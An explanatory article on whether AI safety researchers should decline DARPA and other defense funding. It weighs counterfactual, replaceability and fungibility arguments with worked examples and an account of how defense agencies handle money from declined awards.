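# Counterfactual and fungibility reasoning about declining defense research grants

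## What is the argument against refusing a defense grant?

Some researchers who are offered military funding for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) consider turning it down. In the United States, these offers often come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a military agency that pays outside teams to do research. A common argument against refusing is that it achieves nothing, because the funding agency will give the money to a team that cares less about safety.

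### The AICRAFT exchange

The argument appeared in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. AE Studio, a software company, had posted a call for applications to AICRAFT, its small, exploratory DARPA-funded project. AE Studio has operated since 2016 without outside investors and has about 150 staff. It does client work and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

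AE Studio offered to pick six researchers and lend each of them a managed team of engineers for a two-week sprint. Each researcher would put in about four hours in total and receive $1,000, more than 60 hours of engineering work, and a final report. Applicants had until March 27 to send a 500-word abstract, and the company would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months. It reasoned that alignment researchers have more ideas than they have time to test, while the country has far more general machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists. It also hoped that a success would persuade the government to fund alignment on a scale that private philanthropy cannot reach.

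Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist who used to cover computer science and AI for *Quanta Magazine*, replied that a safety forum should not welcome such posts at all. Rorvig wrote that militaries are "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to misuse, because they want some of their AI to be dangerous. Rorvig saw little safety in aligning an AI system to what a military wants unless the system also had firm moral principles, such as peace and respect for law. Rorvig compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with greener extraction.

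Mike Vaiana of AE Studio answered with some sympathy. Vaiana had once refused to take part in a neuroscience experiment that put an electrode into a living fly's brain, for fear that the fly might suffer. But AICRAFT's money, Vaiana pointed out, came from budget category 6.1, the defense label for basic research, which Vaiana likened to grants from the civilian National Science Foundation. DARPA also pays for work in categories 6.2 and 6.3, which lie closer to application, and AICRAFT belonged to neither. Someone could share all of Rorvig's values, on this view, and still have no reason to stop the project short of wanting to halt basic alignment research everywhere. (A later call from Vaiana offered six more sprints, again with government money.)

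Another participant made the counterfactual argument. If every alignment researcher refused money from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), the department would still build AI systems, but only the remaining talent would work on aligning them, and the result would be worse. The researchers who refused in order to avoid complicity would have helped cause the outcome they feared.

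### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams told a story with the same structure in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J.J.C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to support them all, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons.

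The older man does not much like them either. But if George refuses, the job and the laboratory will still exist, and the older man knows that the post will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. That zeal alarms the older man and is part of why he came to George. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. What should George do?

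The older chemist's case relies on negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they allow as for what they do. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, are committed to this idea because they count the rival's extra weapons research among the consequences of George's refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams used the story mainly to examine what sort of considerations go into George's answer, and what happens to a person's integrity when only total well-being counts, rather than to give a simple counter-example to utilitarianism.

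George's position differs from an AICRAFT applicant's in two ways. George would do good by working slowly at something harmful, whereas a safety-minded researcher (one whose main aim is to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whoever funds the work) hopes to do good by working well at something useful. Williams could also stipulate who would take the job if George refused it, but a researcher with a real offer seldom knows who would get the grant instead and has to guess.

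### Three terms

The *counterfactual effect* of a choice is the difference between what happens if a person makes it and what would have happened otherwise. If George takes the job, weapons research continues, and he seems to contribute to it because he is paid to work on it. But his counterfactual effect is to slow the research, because the zealous rival would otherwise have taken the job and done the work faster.

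*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Money is *fungible* if an agency can spend a sum that one recipient refused on something else. One can hold without the other, though people often treat them as the same idea. For example, suppose the only team in the country that can carry out a certain experiment declines the grant for it. The money is fungible because the agency can still spend it, perhaps on a different program, but the team was not replaceable because the experiment does not happen.

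### What the money pays for

AICRAFT is unusual because most of its value reaches the researcher as other people's labor. AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched in 2026, looks more like what academics mean by a grant, although its awards are technically subcontracts between a university and an organization called Riverside Research. According to *About AI Forge*, a guide by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, an award lasts 12 months and was capped at $1.5 million in the first cycle. It can cover faculty salaries and release from teaching, postdoctoral researchers, student stipends and tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overhead. Computing is provided in addition to the award. The lead researcher has to commit at least 20% of their time, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licenses.

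Most of the research would look familiar to a civilian safety group. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability researchers try to make the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Control researchers try to make the systems reliably do what people intend, and to contain or correct them when they don't. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while an opponent deliberately attacks it. One robustness challenge concerns attackers who slip a small number of corrupted files into a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular situation triggers the hidden fault.

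DARPA says it funds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry underfunds them. It is equally explicit about its military purpose. AI is entering "warfighting functions", and the agency wants safeguards that do not degrade a mission. In one challenge, it says the benefits of letting systems learn continuously in the field outweigh the risks, and it invites researchers to make that learning secure. A team that wins the award therefore works on a real safety problem, but DARPA has already decided that such systems should be fielded.

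Some robustness funding supports work much closer to the battlefield. In its call for proposals *HR001125S0009 SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA sought tools for attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air systems, in order to test them. Vaiana's defense of AICRAFT as basic research would not apply to a program like that, but the counterfactual argument would, because it depends on who else would take the money, regardless of how close the work is to a weapon.

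### The five premises

For the argument to show that a researcher should accept, five things have to be true:

1. The agency still spends the refused money.
2. It spends the money on similar work.
3. The replacement team, meaning the team that receives the money if the first choice declines, is less careful.
4. That difference in care changes outcomes.
5. The difference outweighs what the researcher would otherwise do.

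On their own, the two premises about spending establish at most that refusal achieves nothing. The conclusion that refusal makes matters worse also requires a less careful replacement whose carelessness has effects. Getting from "refusal makes matters worse here" to "accept" then requires the comparison at the end. The LessWrong commenter covered most of this argument in a few sentences but didn't make the comparison, because they didn't discuss what the refusing researchers would do with their time.

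Whether refused money is still spent depends largely on the agency's rules and the time of year, and the answer does not obviously favor one side. If the money lapses, someone who shares Rorvig's view of military AI can count that as a success. A researcher who thinks the project is valuable will count it as a loss, and so has a reason to accept the grant that doesn't depend on what a careless rival would do with it.

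The more freely an agency can move money, the safer it is to assume that a declined grant will be spent, but the less safe it is to assume that the money will stay in the same field. Even within one program, a replacement applicant may not do the same research. Vaiana said that AE Studio particularly wanted ideas that would probably go untested without AICRAFT. If an applicant with such an idea withdraws, someone else can take the place, but the idea will probably go untested.

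**Is the replacement less careful?** That depends on what "careful" means and on who is refusing. George's rival is more zealous about weapons, while the LessWrong commenter had in mind people with less skill at alignment, and a team could be excellent by one measure and poor by the other. If one applicant withdraws from AICRAFT, the place may well go to another alignment researcher who is just as careful. If the whole field withdraws, as the commenter imagined, the replacements are more likely to be worse, but the department can no longer simply pick the next applicant. Someone who makes the argument can't combine the easy replacement in the first case with the careless replacement in the second.

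A basic-research team's care matters only if somebody uses its papers, code or methods in a system and the system behaves differently as a result. It is also uncertain whether the effect would be good. DARPA said when it announced AI Forge that it expected the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Better safety work might therefore give the military a more dependable system and also give it that system sooner. The LessWrong commenter would welcome the dependability, but Rorvig would object to both effects.

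A researcher who declines a defense grant may do the same project with other money, do a better one, or spend the year writing applications. If they accept the grant to keep a careless team from getting it, the gain from doing so has to exceed the value of what they would otherwise have done.

### Four replies

People who reject the argument, or want to complicate it, have four main replies.

One reply concerns signaling. A researcher who refuses publicly may influence colleagues, students, the agency or voters, and those effects can reach well beyond a single award. The five premises leave out this benefit of refusing, so including it changes the final comparison even if the argument is right about where the money goes and who gets it. A researcher who declines by private email gets little of that benefit.

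Another reply is that funding is limited. A program with a fixed number of awards can fund one team only by passing over another, which may be safety-minded too. In AI Forge, for example, each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, according to GovSignals, so a researcher who declines to submit one may be making room for a colleague at the same university. This counts against the premise that the replacement would be less careful. But limited funding outside defense counts in favor of accepting the grant. If a charitable foundation pays the researcher who refused, it has less for its next applicant, and the comparison should include that loss.

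The reply from program design concerns the people who set a program's goals, above all the program manager, the agency official who designs the program, recommends which proposals to fund and oversees the work. If the program manager specifies the goals in detail, a careful team and a careless one may deliver much the same thing, which weakens the premise that care changes outcomes. But researchers inside a program may also be able to influence what it funds next. That would be a benefit of accepting a grant, and the five premises omit it. AE Studio has this second possibility in mind. In *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, Vaiana called the program's effort to get government, universities and industry talking a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

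The last reply challenges the premise that the gain from accepting outweighs the alternative, on the grounds that a grant takes time. A safety-minded researcher has limited working hours, and any spent on a defense project are unavailable for other work that may be more valuable. How much this matters depends on the offer. AICRAFT called for four hours, while an AI Forge award takes at least a fifth of the lead researcher's year, plus the time of postdocs and students who might have worked on another problem.

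## How is the effect of refusing calculated?

The calculation behind the counterfactual argument comes from a debate about careers. In the early 2010s, members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, asked how much good a person does by taking a job that someone else would otherwise have taken. At first, they subtracted the good the replacement would have done from the good the person does in the job. They later qualified this answer so heavily that some of them wished they had not drawn attention to it. Most of the qualifications also apply to grants.

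### Ten lives a week

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a graduate called Sophie with two job offers. She can work as a charity doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in another career and give two-thirds of it to charity. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a doctor. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone else, who might be slightly less efficient and save nine. Sophie's counterfactual effect as a doctor would then be one life saved a week.

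MacAskill concluded that Sophie would do more good in the lucrative job, partly because whoever replaced her there would probably donate very little. The same calculation applies to harmful jobs like George's. If George would produce six units of weapons research a year and his rival would produce ten, his taking the job would reduce the total by four units a year. MacAskill applied the idea to a petrochemical engineer in a moral defense of controversial careers.

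The figures of ten and nine were only an illustration. When MacAskill estimated how much more good a typical graduate could do by donating, he assumed that half the benefit of the charity job would happen anyway. On that assumption, Sophie would save five lives a week, five times as many as in the illustration. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" in practice. He left the complications out because they did not affect his basic philosophical point, but they can change the answer for someone deciding about a particular grant.

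### Why 80,000 Hours changed its mind

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and helped to popularize the argument in its early days. In July 2015 Todd published a partial retraction on behalf of 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. He wrote that some people were disregarding the harm they would do in a job, and others were passing over valuable jobs, because someone else would have done the same harm or good anyway. But the argument shows only that a person's effect is smaller than it looks. A job that appears to do a large amount of harm would still do a lot if the true effect were half the apparent one.

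Todd gave three reasons to doubt that a replacement cancels most of a person's effect. If the person declines a job, the employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. If the employer does find someone, that replacement will probably be worse at the job, since the employer offered it to its preferred candidate first. And if the person accepts, whoever would otherwise have taken the job is free to do something else, perhaps at another socially useful organization.

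He still thought the subtraction was sound in principle, but he withdrew the assumption that a person's direct effect is close to zero. 80,000 Hours had sometimes encouraged that assumption and had used it as a partial defense of taking potentially harmful jobs. He apologized and worried that the simple version of the argument had discouraged people from joining good organizations, including his own. He advised anyone who wanted to rely on replaceability to research the specific case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A researcher with a grant offer could similarly ask a program manager what the funder would do if they declined.

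Just as an employer may leave a post empty, an agency may decide that none of the remaining proposals deserves an award. It is harder to say how much worse the second choice would be. In *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), written for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin simulated random applicants and measured the gap between the best and the second best. When ability followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap shrank quickly as the pool grew and leveled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. When ability was distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap widened as more people applied, which made the top candidate harder to replace.

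Wiblin did not know which distribution of performance fits real jobs. Some evidence suggested that performance follows a bell curve even in complex work such as medicine, but he suspected that the differences at the top are larger in academic research. Employers also misjudge applicants, and the gaps shrank when he added this to the model.

When a program makes several awards at once, the effect of refusing depends on the refusing team's rank. In Wiblin's income-like model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If an agency makes ten awards and the tenth-ranked team declines, the agency loses almost nothing by funding the eleventh instead. If the top-ranked team declines, the eleventh still gets the open award, but the agency loses the full difference between the first and eleventh teams. A researcher who reasons that "they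 have plenty of good applicants" implicitly assumes that their own team ranks near the cutoff.

All of this concerns how well people do the job, not how careful they are. A more productive team increases a project's effect, whether useful or harmful. Todd's point about first choices therefore gives a safety-minded researcher a reason to accept useful work and decline harmful work.

The effect of refusing also depends on what the runner-up would do without the grant. If the runner-up is another safety-minded team, accepting the grant leaves that team free to do other safety work, while declining it ties the team up for a year. In the November 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd noted that this benefit does not arise when the runner-up has no interest in doing good. Someone who argues for accepting a defense grant because the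 money would otherwise go to a careless team therefore cannot also count much benefit from leaving that team free.

Todd also suggested expressing the overall effect as a fraction by dividing what a person really changes by what they seem to achieve directly. If a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but only ten of those patients would have died without that surgeon, the fraction is 10%. He guessed that the labor market alone lowers the average to about half, with individual cases anywhere between zero and one. He thought a correction of that size was usually less important than how valuable the organization's work is and how well the person fits the job.

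### What happens when one supplier leaves

The guess of a half has some basis in economics. In a July 2014 post for 80,000 Hours, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used the introductory model of supply and demand to ask how many extra jobs are created when one more person joins an occupation. The post uses graphs, but the same reasoning gives a short formula for when someone leaves.

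Let *s* be the number of workers who join for each unit the wage rises, and *d* the number of positions employers cut. When one worker leaves, employers are one worker short at the old wage, so they bid the wage up. The shortage closes when the workers who join and the positions cut add up to one, which happens once the wage has risen by 1/(*s* + *d*). Employers have then cut *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a position, so total employment falls by that amount.

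Suppose *s* is 3 and *d* is 1. The wage rises by a quarter of a unit, other workers supply three-quarters of the missing labor, and total employment falls by 0.25. The 0.25 is an average over many such departures. In about one case in four a whole job disappears, and in the rest someone else fills it. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepted that no real firm would notice one extra applicant, but if a thousand applicants together have an effect, each has a thousandth of it on average.

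The extremes follow from the same fraction:

- If employers need a fixed number of workers whatever the wage, *d* is zero and one departure changes nothing. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gives the example of British training places for barristers and doctors, whose number is more or less fixed.
- If employers will take any number of workers at the going wage and none above it, *d* is infinite and employment falls by a full worker.
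- If no other worker responds to a higher wage, *s* is zero, and again the whole job disappears.
- If supply and demand respond equally, employment falls by half a worker.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guessed that banking and consultancy are below a half, because people move easily between those jobs and others. Charity work is probably above a half, because people who strongly want to work for charities stay even when pay drops.

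These are guesses because economists rarely know *s* and *d* for a single occupation. The post cites two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to an individual hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity (the percentage change in supply for a 1% change in pay) between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand were 1, losing one nurse would lower employment by 0.21 nurses with a supply elasticity of 3.8, meaning the nurse would mostly be replaced, but by 0.91 with a supply elasticity of 0.1. The model also assumes that all workers are about equally skilled, so it can't be used to predict whether a replacement would be careful.

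Some employers do not seem to fit the model. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the programmer Ben Kuhn pointed to threshold hiring, in which a firm hires everyone who is good enough. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm that was growing as fast as it could find qualified people. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so turning down an offer leaves the firm one person short. Kuhn thought that outsiders could seldom work out what a firm would otherwise do, and that nobody should use replaceability as a general answer to moral objections.

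Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a hiring threshold has to come from somewhere. A firm that hires everyone above a certain standard will probably raise that standard as its industry gets more crowded and lower it as people leave. The standard looks fixed from inside the firm, but over time hiring comes closer to following supply and demand. Christiano also rejected the idea that uncertainty about hiring decisions favors Kuhn's conclusion. He argued that when nobody can tell what a firm would do, the simple economic estimate is still a better starting point than assuming that one more applicant means one more employee.

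Christiano had already set out what the EA Forum reference page *Replaceability* calls "an alternative view". The person who loses a job to a newcomer takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on through the economy. Nobody can trace that chain, so Christiano proposed looking at the workforce as a whole. A person who chooses work partly on moral grounds slightly changes both what workers collectively are willing to do for money and which work gets done. On this view, a researcher who refuses military money makes military research slightly harder to staff, no matter who gets the grant.

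### Fixed budgets and quality thresholds

In the grant version of the model, research teams are the suppliers and the agency is the buyer. The effect of refusing a grant then depends heavily on how the agency decides when to stop funding proposals.

Suppose a program has money for ten awards of a set size and receives 40 good proposals. If one winner declines, the agency funds the next team on its list and still gets ten projects. In the formula, *d* is zero, and refusing removes no research from the program. The AICRAFT call had six places and looked much like this, provided that more than six applicants had suitable ideas.

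Some programs have a fixed sum of money but no fixed number of awards. If good teams become scarce and the agency has to offer 1% more to attract each one, the same sum buys about 1% fewer projects, which is a demand elasticity of 1. With a supply elasticity of 3, one refusal then reduces the number of projects by 0.25 on average, as in the worked example, even though the agency spends its whole budget.

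Under a quality threshold, the agency has enough money to fund every proposal that is good enough, with some left over. When a team withdraws, no other team takes its place, because everyone else above the threshold already has an award. The program loses the whole project, although the agency can still look for another use for the money. If Christiano is right about thresholds, the program manager may also lower the threshold in the next round, so that weaker teams do some of the lost work.

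A researcher usually cannot tell which rule applies, and an agency may mix them, for example by funding the best proposals up to a budget but leaving money unspent when quality falls too low. Still, "which rule applies?" is a narrower question than "would someone else do it?" and easier to ask a program manager.

### The comparison for a grant

The supply-and-demand model estimates how much research a refusal removes. A researcher deciding whether to accept a grant also needs to know what that research is worth, what else the money might buy, and what they would do with their time.

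GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, describes its method for part of this calculation in *The fungibility question* (2024). It estimates the chance that another funder would pay for a program and the value of what that funder's money would otherwise do. For a program that gives preventive malaria medicine, it put the chance that one of the two largest global malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It rated the alternative use of money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, at about 14% of the value of the malaria program.

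On those figures, and leaving governments aside, a grant in Togo has a 35% chance of achieving its full value and a 65% chance of achieving 14% of it, so on average it achieves 44% of what it seems to. In Sokoto the average is 83%. This difference is one important reason why GiveWell rated the program in Sokoto at around 30 times the value of giving people cash, and the program in Togo at only 11 times.

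When a reader asked where numbers like 20% come from, Chandler Brotak of GiveWell answered that they are "necessarily subjective guesses", and that GiveWell names a single figure because it has to make a decision. Such guesses can be checked afterwards. GiveWell staff looked at mosquito-net distributions that one charity had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them (*Revisiting leverage*, 2018). The same check could be done for grants that researchers have declined.

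The 2018 post also shows why the calculation should include what the money would otherwise have done. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives for its $5,000, or about $6.67 a life. A defense agency is in the same position as the government, so the researcher's project deserves credit only for the improvement over what the agency would otherwise have bought.

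Counterfactual reasoning can favor accepting a grant. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, the forum user abrahamrowe (2025) compares two ways of redirecting a million dollars. Moving it from a project that yields 95 units of value per dollar to one that yields 105 gains ten million units, and so does moving it from a project that yields nothing to one that yields ten. By the same reasoning, a modest safety project may be a very good use of defense money that would otherwise have bought nothing useful. But abrahamrowe thought there was a "fairly strong" objection, which is that people's time may be scarcer than money. A talented person who improves a poor use of funds may be giving up much better work.

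Putting these pieces together gives the following comparison:

**Accepting** = *V* + *I*

**Declining** = (the value of each thing that might happen to the money × its chance, added up) + *T* − *F* + *S*

*V* is the value of the project if the researcher's team does it, and it can be negative. *I* is the value of any influence the researcher gains over what the program does next. If the researcher refuses, *T* is the value of the work they do with the freed time. If that work needs a grant from a foundation, some other safety project may lose funding, and *F* is the value of what is lost. *S* is the value of the signal that refusing sends. Money that nobody spends counts as zero.

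The value assigned to a replacement team should be the value of its project minus the value of the work it gives up. If the project is worth 7 and the other work is worth 3, the net value is 4. This subtraction accounts for Todd's point about the displaced person. All five premises of the counterfactual argument also affect the calculation. Whether the agency spends the money, and on what, determines the chances. The replacement's care and its consequences determine how the replacement's value compares with *V*. The last premise, about what the researcher would otherwise do, concerns *T* and *F*.

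The chances also depend on other researchers. Suppose two safety-minded teams lead the ranking, and each declines because it expects the other to take the award. A third team then gets it, which neither of the first two intended. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) warned that single-player counterfactual reasoning starts to break down in a community whose members change their plans in response to each other. The supply-and-demand formula has a similar limit. It describes one departure from a large market, so it can't be used to predict what would happen in the case the LessWrong commenter imagined, where every alignment researcher refuses.

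### Two invented cases

The numbers in both cases are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Influence and signal are worth nothing (*I* = *S* = 0), the time the researcher frees by declining is worth 4.2, and the safety projects that lose funding as a result are worth 1.4, so declining brings a net gain of 2.8 from the researcher's other work. The declined money has a 0.5 chance of going to another team, a 0.3 chance of going to other defense work worth −1, and a 0.2 chance of going unspent.

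In case A the project is useful. The researcher's team would produce a value of 10, and the replacement team would produce 4. If the researcher refuses, the expected value of the grant money is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.7. Adding the 2.8 from other work brings the total for refusing to 4.5, which is 5.5 less than the value of accepting.

In case B the project does more harm than good, perhaps because it helps the military field an unreliable system sooner. Its value is −3 if the researcher does it and −5 if the replacement does. If the researcher declines, the expected value of the grant money is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −2.8, and the researcher's other work adds 2.8, for a total of 0. Accepting gives −3, so declining is better by 3, even though the replacement would do more harm than the researcher.

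A defender of the counterfactual argument might object that the example gives the replacement only an even chance of getting the money. If the replacement were certain to get it, declining would give −5 + 2.8 = −2.2, which is still 0.8 better than the −3 from accepting. Accepting would be better only if the researcher's other work had a net value below 2. If *T* and *F* are both zero, for example, accepting gives −3 and declining gives −5.

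| | Case A | Case B | Case B, replacement certain | Case B, replacement certain, *T* = *F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 10 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Average value of the refused money | 1.7 | −2.8 | −5 | −5 |
| Freed time minus displaced projects | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Declining | 4.5 | 0 | −2.2 | −5 |
| Better choice | Accept, by 5.5 | Decline, by 3 | Decline, by 0.8 | Accept, by 2 |

The prospect of a worse replacement is not enough to justify accepting a grant, because the researcher's other work also counts. In case B, the researcher improves on the replacement by 2, while the other work is worth 2.8. The usual counterfactual argument omits the other work and is based only on the final column, comparing a careful team with a careless one.

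Knowing that another researcher would take the grant does not always strengthen the case for accepting it. In case A, a certain replacement raises the value of declining from 4.5 to 6.8, because a replacement who produces 4 is better than the other things that might happen to the money. Accepting is then better by only 3.2. If the replacement were as good as the researcher's own team, declining would be better by 2.8, since the useful project would go ahead and the researcher could also do something else.

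In these two cases, the chances of the agency using refused money one way or another don't change which choice is better. Declining in case A is worth at most 6.8, so accepting is always better. In case B, declining is worth at least −2.2, which is always better than the −3 from accepting. A researcher in either position could skip the study of budget rules and think harder about whether the project is useful and what else they could be doing.

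The chances become decisive when the other work has little net value. An offer like AICRAFT's, which took about four hours of a researcher's time, comes close to this. If *T* and *F* are zero in case B and the chances stay the same, declining gives −2.8, only 0.2 better than accepting. Accepting becomes the better choice once the chance of a replacement team rises to about 55%, if the remaining possibilities keep their proportions. Few researchers could tell a 50% chance from a 60% one without knowing a lot about how the agency handles money from declined awards.

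## Where does refused grant money go?

No study tracks what US defense agencies do with the money when a researcher declines a grant. But the rules for choosing proposals and spending public money suggest that an agency will usually spend the grant money on something, particularly if the researcher declines early. The rules give much less reason to expect that another team will do the same project.

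### How DARPA chooses proposals

DARPA doesn't have to rank its applicants, so there may be no next team in line for a declined award. Under DARPA's *Soliciting, Evaluating, and Selecting Proposals under Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements*, a policy it reissued in January 2024, reviewers judge each proposal on criteria that include scientific merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic costs, and they don't have to compare proposals with one another. In its guide to the process, DARPA explains that applicants are not responding to a common description of the work, as builders bidding on a government bridge would be.

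Government employees review each proposal and mark it selectable or not selectable. A selectable proposal has strengths that outweigh its weaknesses, and no flaws that would take extensive negotiation or a new submission to fix. A program may have more selectable proposals than it can afford, so the label doesn't guarantee funding.

The program manager then recommends the proposals that best meet the program's objectives. Reviewers are not allowed to compare proposals, but the manager is supposed to, in order to assemble a balanced program with the money available. The manager must use independent judgment and can overrule a reviewer by documenting the reasons. The director of the technical office normally has the final say, and can approve the recommendations, choose differently or withdraw the program's funding altogether. DARPA's procedure therefore combines a quality threshold with a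 limited budget.

One of the four outcomes on DARPA's sample evaluation form is "Selectable, Not Recommended for Funding." Proposals in this category are the obvious replacements when a winner declines. The manager has to write down why each one wasn't recommended, and the agency has to keep the file. DARPA's steps for selecting proposals and notifying applicants don't include a procedure for funding one of these proposals later, but they don't forbid it. Presumably the manager would write a new recommendation and the office director would have to approve it.

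A rejected proposal's chance of being funded after the winner declines depends partly on why it was rejected. The guide's sample explanations for turning down a feasible proposal include high risk, poor value for money and duplication of another approach. If a manager rejected a proposal because it duplicated the winner's approach, that objection disappears when the winner declines, and much the same research may go ahead. If the manager thought the proposal was too risky, that objection remains, and the manager may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

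Some winning proposals have no similar proposal competing with them. DARPA issues some broad agency announcements for a single program, so all the applicants propose work on a common problem. It issues others for a whole technical office, which reviews unrelated ideas as they come in. If a researcher withdraws an unusual safety proposal from an office, the office may have nothing similar to fund.

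If a researcher asks what would happen to the money, the program manager can share only limited information. Once DARPA has received proposals, all contact with applicants must go through a contracting officer. In feedback sessions, the manager must not disclose how many proposals the agency received or how many it selected. The researcher can still ask whether the program depends on their project, but probably won't learn how many runners-up there are.

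Winning the competition does not oblige either side to go ahead. DARPA's sample letter to a winner is an invitation to negotiate, and if the two sides cannot agree on terms, the agency does not have to make an award.

### Five possible destinations

If a team declines, the money can go to one of five places:

1. Another proposal, usually one that narrowly missed out.
2. Teams already in the program. The manager can give them more work, or pay in full for a project that DARPA had agreed to fund only in part.
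3. Another program, either at the same agency or elsewhere in the Department of Defense.
4. The next year's budget. The agency may carry the money over, or budget officials may notice that it is unspent and give the agency less next time.
5. Nowhere, because the agency's legal authority to spend the money runs out.

The counterfactual argument usually assumes that the refused money goes to another proposal. If it goes to existing teams instead, similar research may still get done, but no careless newcomer joins the program. If it goes to another program, the result could be better or worse than the research the refusing team would have done, and which it is may not depend on the replacement team's attitude to AI safety.

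### When many teams are waiting

The argument fits best when a competition attracts many more good proposals than it can fund. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds basic research by teams from several academic fields, is a good example. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices choose the topics. Applicants first send a white paper, a short outline of their idea, and fewer then submit full proposals.

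In fiscal 2016, the offices received 270 white papers and 88 proposals for 23 awards (Adams, 2024, *DoD Awards $162M to 23 FY 2016 Projects*). The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards* gives similar figures for 2023. UC San Diego reported 276 white papers for the 2024 competition, which led to 30 awards worth $221 million (Department of Defense, 2024). Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) has the newest figures, with many more applicants competing for fewer awards.

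| Fiscal year | White papers | Full proposals | Awards | Full proposals without an award | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 270 | 88 | 23 | 65 | $162 million |
| 2023 | 259 | 90 | 31 | 59 | $220 million |
| 2024 | 276 | – | 30 | – | $221 million |
| 2026 | 451 | 74 | 20 | 54 | $150 million |

In 2026 there were nearly 23 white papers for each award, about twice as many as in 2016. If one of the 20 winning teams had declined, the research offices could have chosen from 54 other full proposals that had all passed at least one round of screening. Other defense competitions are similarly crowded. For the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which gives individual researchers up to $3 million over five years, the Department of Defense received 170 white papers, invited 27 proposals and named 11 fellows.

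The offices have far fewer teams to choose from if they want someone to do the same research. The 88 proposals in 2016 covered 21 topics, or about four per topic, and the offices made roughly one award per topic. If a winner had declined, about three other teams would have remained on the same topic, and they might have planned quite different experiments. The offices could also have given the award to a stronger proposal on another topic.

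Even when many proposals are waiting, the offices may not fund the next one in line. NJIT's *FY25 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* includes the 2025 notice, in which the agencies reserve the right to fund "all, some, or none of the proposals." The Army's listing for the following year's competition, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025), gave a planned total of $170 million, but the awards came to $150 million and 54 teams went without one. The other $20 million would have paid for two or three more teams of average size. The offices may have had less money than they expected, or they may have thought the remaining proposals too weak.

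Declining an award also frees less money for a replacement immediately than the award's full value. The average 2026 award is $7.5 million over five years, and the later payments depend on progress and available funds. If the payments are roughly equal, a team that declines frees about $1.5 million in the current year. The other $6 million would come from budgets Congress has not yet passed.

### Spending deadlines

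When an agency signs an award, it obligates the money, meaning it legally commits to pay. Congress normally gives the Department of Defense two fiscal years to obligate research money. The fiscal year starts in October, so the deadline for fiscal 2026 money is September 30, 2027. After that, the money expires. For another five years, the department can use it to pay for commitments it has already made but, with narrow exceptions, not to start new projects. Then the Treasury cancels whatever is left.

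The timing of a refusal can matter as much as the number of runners-up. DARPA's sample schedule allows 28 days from receiving proposals to approving the winners. If a winner declines shortly afterward, the program manager still has fresh proposals and perhaps more than a year to use the money. If the same team spends months negotiating and pulls out a few weeks before the deadline for using the money, the manager may not have time to negotiate with anyone new. Adding the money to an existing award would probably be quicker.

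University competitions move more slowly. The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) set a deadline of September 5, 2025, for full applications. The department announced the winners on October 29, 2026, almost 14 months later. The winners may have heard earlier, but if one had declined that day, the department would have had 11 months left to obligate the fiscal 2026 money. By then, some runners-up might have found other funding or lost the postdocs they had planned to employ.

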